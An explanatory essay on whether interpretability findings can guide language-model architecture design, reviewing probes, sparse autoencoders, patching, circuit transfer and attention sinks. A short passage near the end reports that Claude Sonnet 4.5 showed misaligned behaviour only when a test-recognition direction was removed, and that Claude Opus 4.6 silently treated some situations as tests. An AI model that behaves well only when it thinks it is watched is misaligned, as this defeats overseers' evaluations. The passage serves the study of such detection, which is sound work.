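# Can interpretability findings justify changes to language model architecture?

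## Language models, internal representations and what a design can assume about them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers choose the *architecture*, which consists of the model's layers, the operations they perform and how they connect. Training then sets the *weights*, the billions of numbers used in those operations. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained model holds information and which internal computations lead to its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists improved network design among the practical goals this understanding might serve.

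Some designers already change a model's architecture to suit a finding about trained models, or an assumption that resembles such a finding. The stated reason for the change depends on a *representational assumption*, a claim about how models encode or process information. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

### One token's path through a transformer

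A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The example here uses the text "The capital of France is" and assumes that each word is one token. It follows the last token, "is", because the model has to predict what comes next from that position.

The model first looks the token up in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets a vector: a few hundred numbers in a small model, up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a learned matrix, and "writes" by adding its result back in. Leaving out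 some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, Attn the attention step and MLP the feed-forward step. Because every step only adds, the final vector equals the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers wrote. Much of interpretability depends on this fact, since it lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from single components.

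Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To decide how much the position of "is" should take from the position of "France", the head computes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at "France". A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

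$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})}{\sum_{s' \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}})}.$$

Here $t$ is the receiving position, $s$ is the source position and $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum stops at $t$ because a mask hides later tokens. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "is". If "France" gets a weight of 0.9, most of what the head writes comes from that token. A head cannot give every position a weight of zero, even when no earlier token is useful.

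The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It projects the vector into a wider space, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (the original one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero) and projects the result back down. Each entry of the wide vector is a *neuron*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common view of this layer as a memory: a neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern, and its outgoing weights add the associated information to the stream. On this view, a feed-forward layer might be where something like "Paris" enters. Many recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3, instead use a *mixture of experts* layer, which has many feed-forward sub-networks and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The model can then hold far more weights than it uses on any one token.

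After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training compares these with the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, measured in *nats* because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.00. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text. When the average falls by 0.01 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens rises by about 1 per cent.

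### Features, circuits and how to test them

A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity by which a model encodes information. Early work tried to interpret neurons one at a time, but single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that have no evident connection. Researchers therefore speak of *features*, which are properties of the input, or of the model's own reasoning, that the model represents in whatever form. Barez and colleagues define the term fairly strictly, requiring that the activity both predict the concept and affect behaviour related to it.

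The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a feature corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations. If so, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in an activation vector $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ changes the model's behaviour to match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness, which a model might represent as one direction, so that inputs involving something furry score high along it.

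The linear representation hypothesis is false as a statement about all features. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect several counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including some models that encode the days of the week as a circle. They conclude that a claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, told white stones from black with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99 per cent on the same model and board when researchers changed only the definition of the feature, training it to tell "my" stones from "your" stones.

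*Superposition* is the further hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and features stored along these interfere with each other only a little if few are active at once. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a single layer can hold exponentially more features than neurons under reasonable assumptions about sparsity, and later layers can still read them easily. That trained language models use this capacity remains a hypothesis. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a tool built with this hypothesis in mind, is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item is one feature.

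A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the induction circuit, for example, one attention head passes each position information about the previous token. A second head uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it then will follow again.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers use *ablation*. They replace its output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measure the loss again with the rest of the model unchanged. If the loss rises from 3.00 to 3.20 nats, the component was contributing 0.20 nats on that text, given the rest of the model. This figure may be too low, because other components can partly take over. But the rest of the model was trained with the component present, so ablation doesn't measure what a model would have learned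 without it, which usually matters more to a designer.

Testing whether an architectural change improves a language model requires a *matched comparison*, in which researchers train two models from scratch, one with the change and one without. Both use the same data, the same amount of computation and, where possible, the same number of parameters. If one model is trained with more computation, a lower loss may come from the extra computation rather than the change.

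### From a finding to a design

Arguments for changing architecture based on interpretability findings often fail to distinguish four claims: a structure exists in some trained models (*existence*), it causally affects those models' behavior (*causal role*), it also appears in other models (*recurrence*), and building it into a new model would improve that model (*benefit*). Each claim can be true while the next is false, as one of the simplest known structures shows.

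A previous-token head is an attention head that puts most of its attention weight on the token just before the current one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for these heads in Pythia, a family of openly released models, at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. At 16 points during training, Trott ran each version on the sentences of ten English stories and measured how much attention weight each head placed on the preceding token. Heads that strongly favored that token appeared across the models, so previous-token heads exist in them.

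Attention weights alone do not establish a head's causal role. A head can place nearly all its weight on the preceding token and still write nothing that later layers use, because the queries and keys determine where it takes information from, while the values and the output matrix determine what it passes on. Trott measured only the attention weights and says that this does not establish a function. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish, for directions in activation space, information that a probe can recover from information that the model uses to produce its output.

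If ablating one of these heads makes the loss jump in one version of a model, the finding may still not carry over to the next version. Whether it does depends largely on which feature is expected to recur. In Trott's data, the heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, at every model size. Their location varied much more. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, and the different sizes agreed even less. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models resolve ambiguous words, also found that the layer holding the key attention heads varied between versions of the 14-million-parameter Pythia. So it looks safe to generalise that models in this family develop previous-token heads, but the claim that layer 3 does this job can fail in a model that differs only in its random start. These models are tiny and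 the behaviour is very simple, so larger structures may carry over better or worse. Barez and colleagues see the same pattern in the wider literature, with good support for recurring algorithms and circuits but weaker, more fragile support for the idea that models converge on the same internal representations.

Suppose that previous-token heads appear in every transformer and that every transformer depends on them. A designer adds a fixed operation that takes little compute and gives each position the vector of the token before it. This might help, because the heads that did this job could learn something else. It might also achieve nothing, because training already produced these heads in the Pythia models within the first 1 per cent of a run of about 300 billion tokens. The presence of the heads is compatible with both outcomes, so finding out which one occurs requires a matched comparison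 of models with and without the operation.

Previous-token heads in an ordinary transformer are *discovered structure*, organisation that training produced without anyone specifying it and that researchers found afterwards. The designer's fixed operation is *imposed structure*, which the architecture or the training objective forces on the model. Discovered structure is evidence about what training tends to produce under a given architecture. Finding an imposed structure in the trained model mainly shows that the constraint held. It is only weak evidence of whether the model would have developed that structure without the constraint, or whether the structure improved the model.

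Impositions also differ in how much they prescribe. Barez and colleagues distinguish structural constraints, such as allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time, from semantic ones. The standard example of a semantic constraint is the concept bottleneck model, which must make its prediction from a list of concepts that people chose in advance. It loses accuracy when the list leaves out something the task needs. Later versions recover the accuracy by letting additional information through the bottleneck, but part of what passes through no longer has a human meaning. Structural constraints don't specify which features the model learns. Sparsity also reduces accuracy, but larger scale can recover the loss.

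A design can also succeed for a reason other than the one its designer gave, or fail even though the designer's account was right. Suppose the model with the built-in previous-token operation reaches a lower loss, but its attention heads still attend to the previous token. The designer's account was then wrong, and the gain came from something else, perhaps easier optimisation. The design is still good, but its success is not evidence for the account, and the next design based on that account may fail. Alternatively, the heads may stop attending to the previous token, as predicted, but take on no more useful function, so the loss doesn't change. In that case the account was right but the design is useless. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the new model's internals as well as measuring its loss.

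### How much a design assumes

There is still a good case for using interpretability in design, because the space of possible architectures is far too large to search blindly. Knowing what trained models use their capacity for suggests which changes to try first, and what each change should do inside the model if the idea behind it is right. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that progress must now come from understanding and improving the model's internal mechanisms as well as from more data and computing power.

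Sharkey and colleagues, however, point out that networks do not naturally divide along the lines of their architectural parts, so a finding may not correspond to any layer or head that a designer could replace. A matched comparison can identify a better architecture without any theory of representations. That theory is also far from complete. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to decompose models fully towards nearer-term safety research, and Smith and seven co-authors (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

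How much weight the objection carries depends on what a particular design needs to be true. The assumptions run, roughly, from weak to strong:

| Kind of assumption | What has to be true | A design or method tied to it |
|---|---|---|
| A regularity in attention | Heads distribute their weights in the same odd way across many texts and models | Gated attention, which lets the model scale down what attention writes |
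| An operation | Models repeatedly need one simple computation | Short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it |
| A location | Information of a given kind sits in identifiable layers | Editing a fact by changing the weights of chosen layers |
| A division of labour | Two kinds of work separate cleanly enough for a dedicated part to take one over | Engram, a lookup memory for short word sequences |
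| A geometry | Features share neurons, and an architecture can stop them | Architectures meant to prevent superposition |
| A set of discovered features | An SAE's dictionary lists units worth teaching to a model | Training a model to predict SAE features |
| A set of named concepts | A list of human concepts covers enough of what the model needs, and each concept stays where the design puts it | Steerling-8B, a model with named concepts built in |

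Anyone with access to a model can check a regularity in attention by reading the weights, without interpreting what they mean. A design built on a list of named concepts requires much more. Each concept must have a stable representation, the model must use that representation for the named concept rather than something correlated with it, and the design must leave room for whatever the list omits. According to Lee and colleagues, evidence for one concept in one layer of one model does not carry over to the next concept, so a design with thousands of concepts needs something like thousands of separate confirmations. Designers accept that burden because a model that really did keep a known concept in a known place would let a person inspect and adjust that concept. A fix for a quirk of attention can lower the loss or steady the training, but it does not promise that kind of control.

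## What interpretability methods can and cannot show about a representation

The methods below all examine already trained models, so none can show benefit, meaning that building a structure into a new model would improve it. They vary widely in how well they support claims about existence, causal role and recurrence. Tests since 2025 have also found that some standard methods give similarly encouraging results even when there is little or nothing to find.

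### Reading information out of activations

A linear probe, like those in the Othello example, computes $w^\top h + b$ from the activation vector $h$ at one layer. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled texts. If the probe then predicts the labels of new texts well, this is evidence that the representation exists in a weak sense, but not that it plays a causal role. A flexible probe can also compute the label from simpler information in the activations. To check for this, researchers can give each word a random label and train the same probe on those labels. If it predicts them almost as well, its high score on the real labels may reflect the probe's ability to memorise rather than how the model organises information.

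A network with random weights is another useful comparison, because probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional scenes, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and an explicit alternative to test it against.

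Unlike probes, the logit lens doesn't need labels. It applies the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores to the residual stream at an earlier layer. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the lens ranks "Paris" first at layer 20 of a 32-layer model. The stream then already holds the answer at that layer, in a form the final matrix can decode. If "Paris" ranks far from the top, the information may be absent, or later layers may still have to convert it into that form. The lens also can't detect information that isn't naturally a next token, such as a count of open brackets.

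In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which partly addresses this problem. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how a small change in each entry of an intermediate vector would change each entry of a later one. The J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one linear map per layer, which researchers use to read an intermediate vector as a list of tokens. Because the map comes from the model's own downstream computation, its readings are more direct evidence of a vector's causal role than those of the logit lens. But the averaged map can be wrong for a particular context, and derivatives describe only the effects of small changes.

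According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the averaged Jacobian. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. It then filters out spurious tokens. In their evaluations, it brought out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They present this work as preliminary, but a reading that changes with the averaging procedure is a poor basis for deciding what a layer is for.

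Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, answers a different question, namely whether two sets of activations are similar overall. Researchers run the same $n$ inputs through two layers, or two models, and collect the activations as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, with each column shifted to have mean zero. In the linear version,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

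where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if someone rotates either space, which makes it possible to compare models whose neurons have no common order. It can therefore offer some support for recurrence. It does not identify any feature, and it has no bearing on causal role.

CKA can greatly overstate how similar two layers are when a few directions have much more variance than the rest, as they often do in language models. Suppose two layers each have one direction with variance 100 and a hundred directions with variance 1, and they share only the large one. CKA's numerator is then 10,000 and its denominator 10,100, so CKA is 0.99 even though the layers have nothing in common in the other 100 directions. Researchers have applied both CKA and the logit lens to Engram, the lookup memory for short word sequences,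 so these weaknesses matter for at least one real design.

### Changing activations and watching the output

Activation patching directly tests whether a component of a model affects its output. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They copy the component's activation from the first run into the second and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it moves a long way, the component carried information that distinguishes the prompts. Researchers have used a variant called causal tracing to locate stored facts.

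Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give a good example of what interventions can show. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they put a statement of harmful intent before each question. They traced the wrong answers to attention, where harm-detecting features on the key side interacted with refusal features on the query side and lowered the attention score on the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent, closing about 87 per cent of the gap. This result would be surprising if their explanation were badly wrong.

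The finding applies to one model and one narrow behaviour, as most patching results do. Patching in an activation from another run can also put the model in a state it never reaches by itself, so the effect may have little to do with how the model normally works. Other components can compensate for the change, as they can with ablation. Smith and co-authors list this "self-repair" among the reasons why complete reverse-engineering still looks far off.

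### Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

With a probe or a patching experiment, the researcher has to know what to look for. The attraction of an SAE is that it might supply the list of features. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds $x$ from it:

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

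Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. The standard objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of the latents' sizes, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. TopK SAEs, a common variant, drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest latents.

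This objective rewards a compact description of $x$, whether or not the model uses that description, because no term in it depends on what the model does with $x$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two true features that always occur together. The penalty is lower when such features are merged. For example, suppose two perpendicular features of length 1 are always active together at strength 1. Two separate latents add 2 to the penalty term, while a single latent pointing between them adds $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and both options reconstruct $x$ perfectly.

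Researchers can't easily measure how often SAEs find the true features of a language model, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When all features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3 of the 3,200. TopK was the exception, with 99.9 per cent.

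Real features are probably not equally common, so they also tried a long-tailed distribution, in which a few features occur often and most are rare. All four SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. The features in this test were independent, which probably made the problem easier than it is with real activations. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is right, and a designer who uses the dictionary as a list of the model's features should expect the rare ones to be missing.

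A second kind of evidence for SAEs is that people, or other language models, can describe the latents in words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how strong this evidence is in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with randomised weights. A large language model then described each sampled latent and used the description to judge where the latent was active. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

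In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. This can happen because text is full of sparse, meaningful structure, such as the presence of a particular word, and a random network preserves much of that structure. An SAE can then find an easily described latent for the word "percent" even in an untrained network.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. In the smaller models, random weights did score lower, and earlier work on one-layer transformers and on models of chess had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues also computed how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and this measure did separate trained models from random ones. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent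 more abstract things, but in the random ones the latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. Trained models thus do contain learned features that SAEs can pick up, but the average description score doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

The features an SAE finds depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those weights. They matched the latents in each pair to maximise total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. In Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of the 32,768 latents were shared, and in Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of 131,000 were. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's latents appeared in none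 of the other eight.

The unshared latents were not all meaningless. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. This suggests that runs may differ because the model has far more features than one dictionary can hold, and each run learns a different subset. Still, shared latents had better descriptions on average, so agreement between seeds is a sensible filter. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Consistent with this, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features reproduce.

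Choosing a different type of SAE doesn't easily solve the problem either. SAEs trained with the penalty term were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of latents shared. But TopK SAEs did best on artificial data with known features, so stability doesn't show that an SAE has found the correct features.

Some of the disagreement between seeds may come from features that no single direction can capture, such as the days of the week, which language models can represent as a circle. Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that moving a model's representation along this circle changes the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They call such a feature irreducible if it can't be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. An SAE represents features only as single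 directions, so it has to cover the circle with several latents, each for one arc. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different seeds might divide such features differently. A designer who treated each latent as a separate feature would then build one seed's divisions into the architecture and leave out the circular structure.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with SAEs whose training was restricted. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to the ordinary ones on the description score (0.87 against 0.90), on picking out a known concept with one latent (0.69 against 0.72),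 and on editing one attribute of an entity without changing its others (0.73 against 0.72).

That comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6. The concept test was a less reliable measure. The SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary one at the same sparsity, presumably because some of its tens of thousands of latents will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right.

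Google DeepMind's team came to a harsher view of SAEs after using them for practical tasks. In March 2025 it published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which Kramár co-wrote. Smith and co-authors later explained that the team had expected a classifier built on a few SAE latents to hold up better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. The team still considers them good for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a person. Once researchers know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset for that purpose instead.

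### Several mechanisms that fit one behaviour

Researchers use attribution graphs to try to explain how a model's features combined to produce one particular output. They first train a substitute for the feed-forward layers, made of sparse features like those of an SAE. They then run it on a single prompt, hold the attention weights fixed, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. They remove the small contributions to make the graph readable. The graph is a hypothesis about the features' causal roles, which researchers test by suppressing some of those features in the original model. It can mislead if the substitute computes the same output differently from the original model, and it covers only the prompt they ran.

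A designer would prefer an account that holds for every prompt, but that requires reading the weights that connect features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why this would be difficult even with a perfect list of features. All features pass through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so calculated connections appear between unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. A designer who based a circuit on such weights could copy a connection that does nothing or harms the model.

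Even a complete search of a very small network doesn't always settle how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs, which is true when exactly one input is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same output but use different intermediate steps. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation and apply the field's tests.

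In one study, researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answer without the rest. They found many with zero error, and the neurons in each could be interpreted in several consistent ways. They then started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. The usual test for this is *interchange intervention accuracy*, which measures how often swapping the matched activations between inputs changes the output exactly as swapping the algorithm's own variables would. They tried only two algorithms, and each got a perfect score at several places in the network.

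Matching a network to an algorithm gets easier still if researchers may use any function to translate between activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, such a function can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, a randomly initialised language model that could not do the task reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, which came from the translation function. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, but then the result depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which is false for some features.

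Méloux, Portet and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an explanation need not be unique, and is good enough if it predicts what the model will do or lets someone control it. That standard is reasonable for correcting one model but less reasonable for designing a new one, because two explanations that fit the old model equally well can imply different design changes.

### Whether a finding transfers to another architecture

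Most of this evidence comes from a few model families, while a designer plans to build something different. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared circuits in two families with different attention mechanisms. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses *grouped query attention*, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.

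Venkatesh tested three behaviours: induction on random repeated tokens, recall of simple facts, and working out who receives something in a sentence like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". For each model, Venkatesh disabled attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80 per cent. The table shows how many heads this took.

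| Model | Finding the recipient | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The facts in the last column are the ones every model in a family knew. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does.

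The difference is large, but its cause is uncertain. The two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and Venkatesh says that isolating the effect of grouped attention would require matched models with and without it. The prompts for recalling facts were also formatted differently for each family. The counts may not be comparable, because disabling one shared key-value head in Qwen2.5-1.5B affects six query heads at once. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper reports eight heads for recalling facts in its text but one in its table.

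It is also unclear whether these heads are specific to the tasks. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for finding the recipient and the most important head for facts are both in the first layer. Disabling a head that early could damage all later computation. Venkatesh checked that disabling a random head in a middle layer does no harm, but a better control would be to disable the same first-layer heads and measure the effect on ordinary text.

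As with Trott's previous-token heads, the ability seems to carry over but the layout of the heads doesn't. Pythia and Qwen2.5 can both do induction, but a map of the heads responsible in Pythia would be useless in Qwen2.5. Even within Pythia-6.9B, the number of heads needed to recall facts fell from 93 to 4 when Venkatesh switched to using all the facts the model knew. If attention design does rearrange circuits this much, an architectural change can remove the structure that a designer cited to justify the change.

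### How researchers judge the field

The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic give somewhat different reasons for turning away from full reverse-engineering. Smith and co-authors say they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, but afterwards could not say what a better score meant. They now want researchers to choose tasks with measurable results and try the simplest method first. They see some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models.

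At Anthropic, Lindsey gives more weight to urgency and favours research that pays off within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss something. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that the company needs to explain incidents in which its models misbehaved. These reasons imply that full understanding would come too late for these purposes, not that it is impossible.

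Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, questioning the value of the whole approach after more than a decade of research. Neel Nanda, a founding figure of the field who works at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

Some people still defend that vision. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track, though AI was advancing faster. In August 2026 Turner and colleagues, also at Anthropic, were still working towards reading a network as one reads a computer program. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse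 and predictable enough to study directly. If that holds up, some of the trouble with SAEs comes from the tool rather than the networks.

An essay critical of the pragmatic turn, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that when methods have to beat simple baselines on a task, the work that survives is whatever improves the metric, whether or not anyone understands more. This is a problem for designers in particular, because a steering vector that suppresses an unwanted behaviour can be very useful and still not show how to build a better layer.

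### Diagnosis and design need different evidence

Partial and even non-unique accounts have already been useful for diagnosis. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 measured a 0 per cent rate of misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, obtained from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Smith and co-authors point out that the researchers' very incomplete understanding of the model was enough for this.

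*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool of this kind. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, and a description can include things that were never in the activation, so the auditors checked the important cases with independent methods.

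Researchers can run checks like these because the model they are studying already exists. If a description is wrong, an intervention can reveal the error within hours, and the finding doesn't have to hold for any other model. A designer has to commit to a claim before the new model exists, assuming that it will still hold after the architecture is changed and the model is trained from scratch. The designer may learn that the claim was wrong only after paying for the training run.

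This problem hardly affects a design based on a regularity in attention, which the designer can read from the weights. It matters more when a designer trains a new model to reproduce SAE latents, because the designer has to choose one dictionary. For Llama 3 8B, about 70 per cent of that dictionary would have been different with another random seed.

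## Attention sinks and gated attention

In most language models, many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. This well-documented pattern is called an *attention sink*. For example, in "The capital of France is", a head at "is" may give "The" a weight of 0.9, although "The" barely helps find the answer.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the phenomenon after running into it while trying to limit the memory models use on long texts. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent ones saves memory. When they kept the latest 1,024 tokens in Llama-2-13B, the model broke down once the first tokens had dropped out, with a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so this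 is a loss of 8.55 nats. Keeping the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 brought perplexity down to 5.40, or 1.69 nats. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but it mattered little which ones. Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens, and several model families ran stably with it on texts of 4 million tokens.

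### Why softmax produces sinks

The usual account starts from the fact that a head's weights must sum to one. Suppose a head compares its query with three earlier tokens and all three scores are 0. Each token contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax and gets a weight of one third, so the head writes the average of their values into the residual stream even though none of them was a good match. Now add a first token with a score of 4. It contributes $e^4 \approx 54.6$, and the other three together get

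$$\frac{3}{3 + e^4} \approx 0.052,$$

or about 5 per cent. The first token takes the other 95 per cent.

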